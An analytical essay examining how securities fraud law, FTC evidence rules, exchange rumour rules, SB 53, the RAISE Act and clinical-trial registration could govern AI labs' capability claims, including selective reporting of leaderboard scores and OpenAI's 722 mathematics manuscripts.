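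Small companies seem to have suffered most. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies lost an average of 17% of the analysts who covered them, while large companies gained 7%. Small companies also had to offer investors higher returns, particularly if their business was hard to explain. A frontier lab's business is hard to explain too, but a company worth a trillion dollars is unlikely to lack analyst coverage.

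Private meetings also continued, and they seem to help the investors who attend. In *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) obtained records of all the one-on-one meetings between investors and the senior managers of one company on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors who met the managers made better-informed trades, and the benefit was concentrated among hedge funds. One company is a small sample. The managers may also have broken no rule, since a skilled investor can learn from facts that would mean little to anyone else. A lab's investors could learn in the same way from remarks about an unreleased model.

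The evidence suggests that the rule reduced private tips without silencing most companies. This evidence is weaker for capability claims, because the studies mostly concern earnings. A company eventually has to publish its earnings, and investors can then compare them with what executives said, but it may never publish a test result from an unreleased model.

### When an exchange asks about a rumour

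Stock exchange rules come closer to a duty triggered by a hint. A Nasdaq-listed company must normally publish material information promptly, but it can keep a plan secret if it can prevent leaks and early disclosure would harm the business. If rumours or unusual trading suggest that the information has leaked, Nasdaq may require a clear public announcement, even if the company did not start the rumour. The company may also need to deny a false rumour that is affecting its shares. The New York Stock Exchange's rule is firmer and calls for a "frank and explicit announcement" when news has leaked.

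In practice, exchange staff notice a sudden price change and phone the company, and they can halt trading while the news spreads. These rules matter for AI because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are listed on Nasdaq. But the rules' wording leaves a lot to judgment, and the ultimate penalty, removing a company from the exchange, would hurt the shareholders the rules are meant to protect. Courts have generally not let investors sue over a breach.

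Other places have stricter rules. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company that has delayed publishing inside information must publish it as soon as possible if a rumour is accurate enough to show that the information has leaked. Hong Kong's exchange, where the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax are listed, can ask a company about unusual trading. The company must then announce any relevant information or, if the exchange requests it, state that its directors know of none.

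All these rules apply to the company whose shares have moved, which may not be the company that made the claim. When news of Claude Mythos leaked in March 2026, Nasdaq could have asked CrowdStrike why its shares were falling, but CrowdStrike knew little more than anyone else, and Anthropic, which had the answers, wasn't yet listed.

### Applying the rules to a lab

The table assumes that Anthropic, now listed, has a material result from an unreleased model and that someone passes it on.

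| What happens | Does Regulation FD require a public announcement? |
|---|---|
| The chief executive tells a hedge fund | Yes, at the same time |
| The chief executive tells a hedge fund that has agreed to secrecy | No |
| The chief executive briefs government officials or a reporter | No |
| A customer tests the model before release | Normally no |
| The company posts the result on an account it has named to investors | No, it has already told the public |
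| The chief executive posts it only on an account the company hasn't named | Possibly, as at DraftKings |
| A researcher posts it without permission | No |

Early testing is more complicated than the table suggests, because a company can be both a tester and a shareholder. Google was one of the first partners to use Mythos Preview and has also invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic could foresee that Google would trade on what it learned, the rule would apply to their conversations unless Google had agreed to keep the information confidential. Labs have commercial reasons to insist on such an agreement anyway. A private briefing of officials, like the one planned for January 2025, needs no agreement, because the rule doesn't cover disclosures to officials.

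Like OpenAI, private Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are outside the rule. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York but qualifies for the exemption for foreign companies.

The post "We saw a result tonight that changes our timelines" would almost certainly not break Regulation FD, because its author is a researcher, not an executive or someone who regularly speaks to investors.

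Suppose instead that Anthropic's chief executive wrote the post on a personal account that the company hadn't named to investors. The SEC would still have to show that the sentence itself conveyed something material, and Siebel suggests that a court might find it too vague. If the SEC won, Anthropic's duty would have been to publish the same sentence more widely. Investors would all have seen the hint at the same time, but they still wouldn't have known what the result was.

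An exchange could do more. If Anthropic's shares jumped 10% after the post, Nasdaq could ask whether there was undisclosed news and press for an announcement. It wouldn't matter whether the author was a covered speaker. But if the shares didn't move, Nasdaq would have little reason to ask, even if the result had serious implications for public safety.

### Extending the rule to private labs

There is a reasonable case for treating OpenAI like a listed company. It raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, 2026), more than either SpaceX or Anthropic raised by listing. Its claims can move the shares of its suppliers and rivals. Outsiders also learn about private labs haphazardly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) counts 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17,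 2026, none of them written by Anthropic.

Regulation FD applies to any American company that must report to the SEC, so the lower thresholds that Strauss and colleagues suggest would bring OpenAI under it without Congress writing a special rule for AI. OpenAI would then also have to submit annual reports and all the other required filings, and it might well object. When it announced its draft filing in June, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), though it didn't say what they were.

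Extending Regulation FD alone would cost less but also achieve less. The rule protects people who trade with someone better informed. Few members of the public can buy OpenAI's shares directly, and the large investors who can buy them usually negotiate for private information and sign confidentiality agreements, which the rule allows. The extension would mainly affect remarks to investors who hadn't signed such an agreement. Former employees who sell their shares to those investors might benefit. Someone who owned shares in a rival or a supplier would benefit only if the remark was also material to OpenAI.

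Lawmakers could widen the rule so that a lab that told any outsider important news about its models had to tell everyone. The SEC's experience in 2000 is a reason not to. A rule covering every outsider would apply even when a lab confidentially warned a company that its software was insecure, or let an independent evaluator test a model. Allowing these would require broad exceptions, which would make the rule much like the present one.

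A version of the exchanges' rumour rules would be more useful for hints. It could let a regulator ask any lab above a certain size, listed or not, about a widespread rumour concerning its models. The lab would have to confirm, deny or correct the rumour. The regulator would need a clear threshold for asking, such as a sharp fall in other companies' shares that coincided with the rumour. In March 2026, such a power would have let officials question Anthropic instead of CrowdStrike.

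The main difficulty is whether to let labs say "no comment". If they may decline to answer, they will tend to deny false rumours and decline to discuss true ones, and investors will soon learn to treat a refusal as confirmation. If they must always answer, anyone could force a lab to reveal its unreleased models by starting enough rumours. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking rarely and accepting some answers in private, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment as well as the lab's word.

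## Misleading statements and sales talk

Regulation FD doesn't stop a company from misleading everyone at once, but older and broader laws deal with false claims. The SEC has had a general rule against securities fraud since 1942, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. In 2025, California added a clause written for frontier labs. If these laws already stop labs from misleading people, the case for a new disclosure duty is much weaker.

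### The general ban on securities fraud

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. Whoever brings the case must show that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was extremely reckless.

The rule covers any security, including shares in a private company, so it applies to OpenAI whenever it raises money. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million as the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. Saniger had told investors that Nate's AI completed over 90% of purchases without human help. According to the charges, the true figure was effectively zero, and contract workers placed the orders by hand.

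Investors in a listed company have less to prove in court, however. Investors normally have to show that they relied on the false statement, but in Basic v. Levinson the Supreme Court let people who trade in an efficient public market presume reliance, because the price already reflects what the company has said. Someone who bought OpenAI shares privately would have to prove that they relied on a false post, but someone who bought Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq wouldn't need to have read it.

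People who own shares in other companies have little protection against an AI lab's false claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that investors can't sue a company for false statements about itself if they bought a different company's shares. By that reasoning, CrowdStrike's shareholders couldn't have sued Anthropic in March 2026 even if its claims about Mythos had been invented.

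### Silence and half-truths

A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in Macquarie v. Moab (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that was bound to shrink the market for this oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%.

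An investor, Moab Partners, argued that Macquarie committed fraud by not discussing the trend, because SEC regulations required it to. The Court unanimously disagreed. Failing to make a required disclosure doesn't by itself violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements, although the SEC can still punish the failure under other rules. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had "dessert", but not by saying nothing.

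A lab can therefore keep an unreleased model secret without breaking this part of the rule, but once it talks about the model, it must include whatever listeners need to avoid being misled. When OpenAI previewed o3, Mark Chen mentioned the "aggressive" computing settings behind its FrontierMath score. Had he left this out, the claim would have been a fairly clear half-truth. An investor could still argue that Chen should have warned that customers might not get those settings, but would then have to prove that OpenAI knew this at the preview.

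Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems was false, not just misleading, because GPT-5 hadn't solved them. But it wasn't fraud if Weil misunderstood what "open" meant on Thomas Bloom's website.

### Opinions and puffery

Speakers often try to avoid liability by presenting a fact as an opinion. The Supreme Court considered in Omnicare (2015) how far this protects them. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its share offering documents that it believed its contracts were legal. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

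In Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, supports it with a false fact, or implies a basis for it that doesn't exist. For example, if a company states that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume that it has made some serious inquiry. The statement may mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer or ignored its lawyers' advice. The case concerned a statute on share offerings, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

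Greg Brockman's remark that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI would be hard to attack under this test. He had presumably seen many evaluation results, and there is no accepted definition of AGI by which they could prove him wrong. The remark would be easier to attack if OpenAI's own evaluators had just told him that its models failed the company's definition and he had not disclosed it.

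Courts also dismiss claims based on puffery, or vague praise, but a technical term can make a statement specific enough for a court to test. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, whose executives had called their cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The judge let investors sue over "Level 4", because an engineering body's standard defines it. The judge did not let them sue over "fully driverless", because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car.

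OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity resembles "Level 4", because OpenAI has published a definition of the level. "Welcome to the AGI era" has no such standard. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise their clients that the "safer course" in public is plain, nontechnical language that nobody can measure against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, but a lab that follows it will give outsiders less to check.

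### Forecasts

Many capability claims are about models that a lab hasn't finished. In 1995, Congress gave companies protection for forward-looking statements, such as plans and predictions, because it feared companies would stop making forecasts if every wrong one led to a lawsuit. A company is protected in a private lawsuit if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove the speaker knew the forecast was false.

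The protection has important limits:

- It doesn't apply when the SEC brings the case.
- It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so OpenAI doesn't have it.
- It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Companies going public still warn investors about their forecasts because judges had developed their own, narrower protection before 1995. Cooley's *Special note regarding forward-looking statements*, a template for IPO documents, tells readers not to rely on such statements "as predictions of future events".

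The protection also covers only the part of a statement that is about the future. When Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", the timing was a forecast, but whether OpenAI already had such models was a matter of fact.

### Evidence before advertising

The FTC's rule on advertising comes closer to a duty to have evidence. Since a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn ointment, the agency has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if the tests support the claim. How much evidence it needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. If the company cites a particular level of proof in an advertisement, such as a laboratory test, it must have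 at least that.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It considers what reasonable consumers would take from the whole advertisement, so a misleading implication can break the rule. Puffery is exempt here too. A company must show the FTC its evidence on request but doesn't have to publish it.

Three cases show how US agencies have treated exaggerated AI claims. The FTC brought the first two, and the SEC brought the third.

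| Company | Claim | What the agency found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | The company hadn't tested whether the chatbot was as good as a lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text | No fine, but the company needs evidence for future claims and had to notify customers |
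| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to step in for the vast majority of orders | No fine, partly because of the company's poor finances |

Workado's case most resembles a dispute over a benchmark. The detector's developers had trained it mainly on academic writing, but the company advertised it for text in general. The FTC could show the gap because the product was on sale and outsiders could test it.

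The penalties were small, partly for legal reasons. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. The SEC charged Presto under provisions that don't require an intent to deceive, so it can pursue careless claims to investors as well as dishonest ones.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

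Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid concern about AI security incidents that the companies hadn't previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, then reported that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas.

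Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what is known about the subpoenas, nearly all of it from one unnamed person. Each is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials. It also plans to question executives under oath and send demands to other AI organisations.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But the reports describe an inquiry prompted by safety incidents, and they don't mention any specific capability claim. The FTC can also issue a subpoena without accusing a company of wrongdoing. It generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so the public may learn little from them unless the agency brings a case.

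### California's clause on catastrophic risk

SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety framework. Unlike the law's reporting duties, the ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement, including in an interview or a social media post.

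The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The law would therefore cover a false claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but not an inflated mathematics score.

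The clause could also apply to exaggerated warnings. Some critics regarded Anthropic's description of Mythos as advertising. A lab that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger to make its model sound impressive would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless assurance isn't exempt.

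*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. It applies only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers are bound by the ban but don't face this penalty. Only California's attorney general can seek it.

A million dollars is very little for the biggest labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The damage to its reputation might matter more. Staff could also expose a false claim that outsiders cannot check, and Kodama and Chen note that California protects employees who report one to the authorities.

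New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Pao and colleagues, it bans materially false or misleading content in the risk summaries and incident reports that labs send to the state. The governor announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would cover lies in confidential reports that the public never sees.

### Anthropic's prospectus

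A company that sells shares to the public faces much stricter liability. It must first file a registration statement with the SEC, consisting mainly of a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement or the omission of a required fact. Silence can therefore create liability here, although it isn't fraud under the rule in Macquarie. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that manage the sale are also liable unless they show they investigated properly.

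A false capability claim in a registration statement can expose a lab to far greater liability than an exaggerated post. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and it became effective on November 18, when the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If the shares had fallen to $60 by the time investors sued, and the investors showed that a sentence in the statement about Claude's abilities had been materially false, each buyer who still held the shares could claim up to $23 a share. That would be about $22.5 billion for the whole offering, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

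This helps explain why companies become guarded before an offering. Anthropic's June notice that it had submitted its confidential draft contained little else and didn't mention Claude. The company issued it under an SEC rule that strictly limits the contents of such announcements.

The prospectus was far longer and more candid. It runs to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Warnings protect a company because investors find it hard to complain about a danger they read about before buying.

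Anthropic's warnings went well beyond the usual ones about competition and regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its best models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes another warning that the company's ability to measure whether its models are aligned, that is, reliably pursue the goals their developers intended, "may decline".

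The tenses in these passages matter because a company that describes a past event as a mere possibility may be telling a half-truth. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook on this basis. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and the investors alleged that it already knew this had happened. When Anthropic wrote that its models "have demonstrated" dangerous capabilities, it made a capability claim about something that had already happened, in a document for which it is strictly liable.

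The threat of liability doesn't prevent all exaggeration. SpaceX went through the same process and still called itself the most ambitious "innovation engine on (and off) Earth" in its prospectus, according to The Information. A court would probably treat that as puffery. Liability can also make a company vaguer. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The sentence on this subject in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by ABC News, begins "Concerns have been raised" and gives no number.

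Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that the company had no comfortable choice, because describing the risk as its own researchers do would give plaintiffs' lawyers a written admission, while softening the language would contradict a senior safety researcher who had spoken publicly. The law is built around financial losses. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

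The SEC doesn't confirm that a prospectus is accurate, either. Its staff can ask a company to support a claim, and they often question phrases such as "market-leading". But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Buyers can sue if a claim proves false, but they don't receive the test results behind it.

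### The timelines post under each rule

None of these laws would be likely to catch the invented post, "We saw a result tonight that changes our timelines."

| Rule | The post as written | A version that might break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Probably too vague to be material | The lab's chief executive invents the result during a fundraising round |
| FTC rule on evidence | Doesn't advertise a product | The lab tells customers that its next model can replace their accountants, without having tested it |
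| SB 53 | Isn't about catastrophic risk | "The result proves our model can't help anyone make a weapon", when tests showed that it could |
| RAISE Act's ban on false reports | Isn't a report to the state | The lab leaves a dangerous result out of a risk summary, which makes the summary misleading |
| Section 11 | Isn't in a registration statement | The lab describes a result that never happened in its prospectus |

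The post could mislead people badly enough to raise a question under Rule 10b-5. Suppose the result was a failed training run and the researcher now expects AGI later than before. Every word of the post would be true, but it would be a half-truth, because most followers would believe the opposite of what happened. An investor suing under the rule would still have to prove that the researcher meant to mislead people or was reckless, and that a reasonable investor would have cared about a sentence with so little information.

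The investor would also have trouble suing the lab. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement counts as its maker, and a lab doesn't control what a researcher writes on a personal account. The protection for forecasts wouldn't decide the case, because "changes our timelines" is only partly a prediction, and "we saw a result" is a statement about the past that is false if there was no result.

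The answer would be similar if the post were treated as an opinion. The post implies that the researcher has some basis for revising a forecast, and a surprising test result would be enough, even if colleagues found a bug in the test the next day. Some courts require a company to correct a statement once it learns that the statement was false when made, but a sentence this vague contains almost nothing to correct.

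### Whether enforcement is enough

Opponents of a new duty can point out that the existing rules are broad. They cover listed and private companies, and they apply to AI without any new definition of a model or a benchmark. Private lawsuits add to agency enforcement. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. The rules also have some effect before anyone goes to court, since Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it.

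Enforcement may also become easier as labs file more reports. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but it had dragged her about 20 feet. The company had to describe the accident to regulators, and a court compared that account with its public statements. Pao and colleagues expect lawyers to compare labs' safety reports with their public claims in the same way.

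Legal action is also slow. Investors in the Cruise case sued in December 2023, and the court didn't let their main claims go ahead until March 2025, still before any trial. Presto made its false statements between 2021 and 2023 and settled with the SEC in 2025. A court judgment on OpenAI's preview figure for o3 would have come long after customers had moved to newer models.

Claims about unreleased models are harder to challenge. The 1995 law that protects forecasts also requires investors to explain in detail why a statement was false before they can demand the company's internal documents. Investors can't test an unreleased model, so they need evidence from a leak, a whistleblower or an official report. The FTC can demand documents without that evidence, but it has many other industries to watch and must choose its targets.

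Under present law, courts and agencies can both force a lab to produce evidence for its claims. But the evidence goes to an opponent or an official, usually after people have acted on the claim, and often stays confidential. A true claim creates no duty to publish anything, even if nobody outside the lab can verify it.

In 1971 the FTC adopted a more demanding system. It ordered companies across whole industries, starting with carmakers, to submit the evidence for their advertising claims, and it made their responses public. It didn't need to suspect a particular company of lying. In 1984 the agency concluded that these industry-wide orders had been costly for everyone and had helped enforcement little more than case-by-case requests, and it went back to asking individual companies in private.

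That experience is a reason not to demand evidence for every claim a lab makes. A narrower system might work better, because only a few companies train frontier models and an official could limit requests to specific claims about unreleased models, such as a benchmark score. Specialists could then read the labs' answers, since the answers companies gave in the 1970s were often too technical for ordinary shoppers.

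## Registering tests before the results are known

A regulator that demands the evidence for a capability claim can still be misled, because the lab chose which result to announce. A lab that runs 20 tests and publicizes only the best result can hand over genuine records of that test without mentioning the other 19. Medical researchers had the same problem, and their remedy was to register trials before the results were known.

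### The missing antidepressant trials

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial in advance, so the company can't hide a failed trial or change a trial's goal unnoticed. Medical journals, which doctors read, contain only the trials that someone chose to write up.

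*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the two sources for 12 antidepressants tested on 12,564 patients. The table uses figures from a later review, *Reporting bias in medical research*.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
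| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs still beat a placebo on average in the FDA's data, but the published results made the benefit look about a third larger.

Most of the failed trials were never published, and eleven others were published with a positive message. A failed trial can be easy to present as positive because trials usually measure many things, such as several scales of mood, sleep and anxiety. If a drug does nothing, each measure still has about a 5% chance of showing a "significant" benefit by luck. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who picks the main measure afterwards therefore has about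 a 64% chance of being able to make a useless drug look effective, compared with 5% for a researcher who has to name one measure in advance.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, describe a subtler case. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had failed. The company's article combined them and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. Readers learned only on the fifth page of the results that each trial had failed separately.

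### From a journal rule to a law

The US government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The condition took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. The editors had no legal power, but drug companies needed the journals to reach doctors.

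In 2007, Congress made registration a legal duty for many clinical trials. The person or organisation running a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the main and secondary outcomes it will measure. A summary of the results is due within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, though a company still seeking approval for a new product can postpone this. The government can fine violators more than $10,000 a day.

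The law leaves out the earliest drug trials, studies that only observe patients, and most research on talking therapies or diet. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports an internal FDA estimate that the law applies to fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. It was also unclear for years which trials the law covered, and the detailed regulations took effect only in 2017, a decade after Congress passed it.

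### Fewer successes after registration

If researchers had been choosing flattering measures, successes should have become rarer once they had to commit to one measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

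Unpublished trials can't easily explain the drop, because nearly all trials of this size reach a journal. Switched outcomes might explain it. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one, they could have claimed success in almost half of these trials.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't prove registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. In their data, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so the researchers must have registered them partway through. Registration might still have discouraged a late switch, but it can't have shaped the original plans.

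Studies of the 2007 law found better reporting too. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA had approved. The share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 10% before the law to 100% after it. Before the law, companies left ten of the 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished and published seven in a misleading way. After it, they published all six unsuccessful trials, one of them misleadingly. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that the share of trials with reported results rose from 15% to 84% for high-risk heart devices.

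Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants. Companies had published seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%) honestly, while the other eight were still missing or misleading. For the older drugs, the honest share was 11%, using a slightly different count from the one in 2008. The researchers suspect that the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved matters anyway.

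### Late results and rare penalties

Organisations often missed the deadline for reporting results. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial whose results were due by September 2019 under the 2017 regulations. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reporting on time. Drug and device companies did better than universities and hospitals, and organisations with many registered trials did far better than those with few.

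The latest figures aren't much better. In April, just after sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think most failures have more ordinary causes, such as staff leaving, missed deadlines or a sponsor that no longer exists, but doctors still don't get the results.

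The threat of a fine has been mostly theoretical. Between 2013 and April 2026 the FDA sent 232 preliminary warnings. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight formal notices and no fines against the recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices in October. When campaigners petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Califf and colleagues, who include FDA officials, reply that most recipients of a warning then submit their results. If so, the agency could presumably have obtained many more results by sending more warnings.

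A similar law for AI might get better compliance. Frontier labs resemble the large, experienced sponsors that report most reliably, and a regulator could check a few labs far more easily than thousands of hospitals. But experience with medical trials suggests that someone has to check, and that gatekeepers with something researchers want, such as the journals that required registration for publication in 2005, can achieve more than a fine that nobody imposes.

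### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The closest AI equivalent to the missing antidepressant trials is the selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website, run by the organisation LMArena, put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that labs like to quote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

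Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose 27 variants all have a true score of 1,300, but luck in the voting moves each measured score up or down, typically by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,320 on average. A rival that tests a single, equally good model will score about 1,300 and look worse. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck when they entered two identical copies of a model and the copies received different scores.

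Real variants also differ in quality, so a lab that picks the best is partly doing honest product development. The 27 tests mislead readers who take the winner's score for the result of a single test. LMArena replied that fresh votes after a release would correct much of the error, that it had publicly described its policy on private testing since March 2024, and that showing scores for models nobody could use made no sense.

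LMArena refused to publish the private scores, but it agreed to revise how it chose which models to show visitors, because Singh and colleagues had found that the large companies' models received a disproportionate share of the votes. Earlier in April 2025, it had tightened its policies after a different problem with Llama 4. Meta had entered a version tuned to please voters, which reached second place, but the version it released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Neither change would show readers how many variants a lab had tried. A registry would show this if the lab had to enter each variant before the voting began.

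### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Its success rate was therefore 372 in 4,000, or about 9%. This is remarkable for research problems, but nobody could have worked it out from the manuscripts. The same 372 results would mean a rate of 0.9% if the model had tried 40,000 problems, or 93% if it had tried 400. A mathematician deciding whether to spend money on the model needs to know the actual rate.

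The 9% also depends on what OpenAI counted. "Solutions or progress" mixes finished proofs with partial results, and anyone who decides what counts as progress after seeing the output can be generous. A list of neglected but easy problems would also give a higher rate than a list of famous ones. Thomas Bloom avoided both difficulties by choosing 68 Erdős problems in advance and reporting every failure. His test worked much like a registered one, although its main purpose was to compare models.

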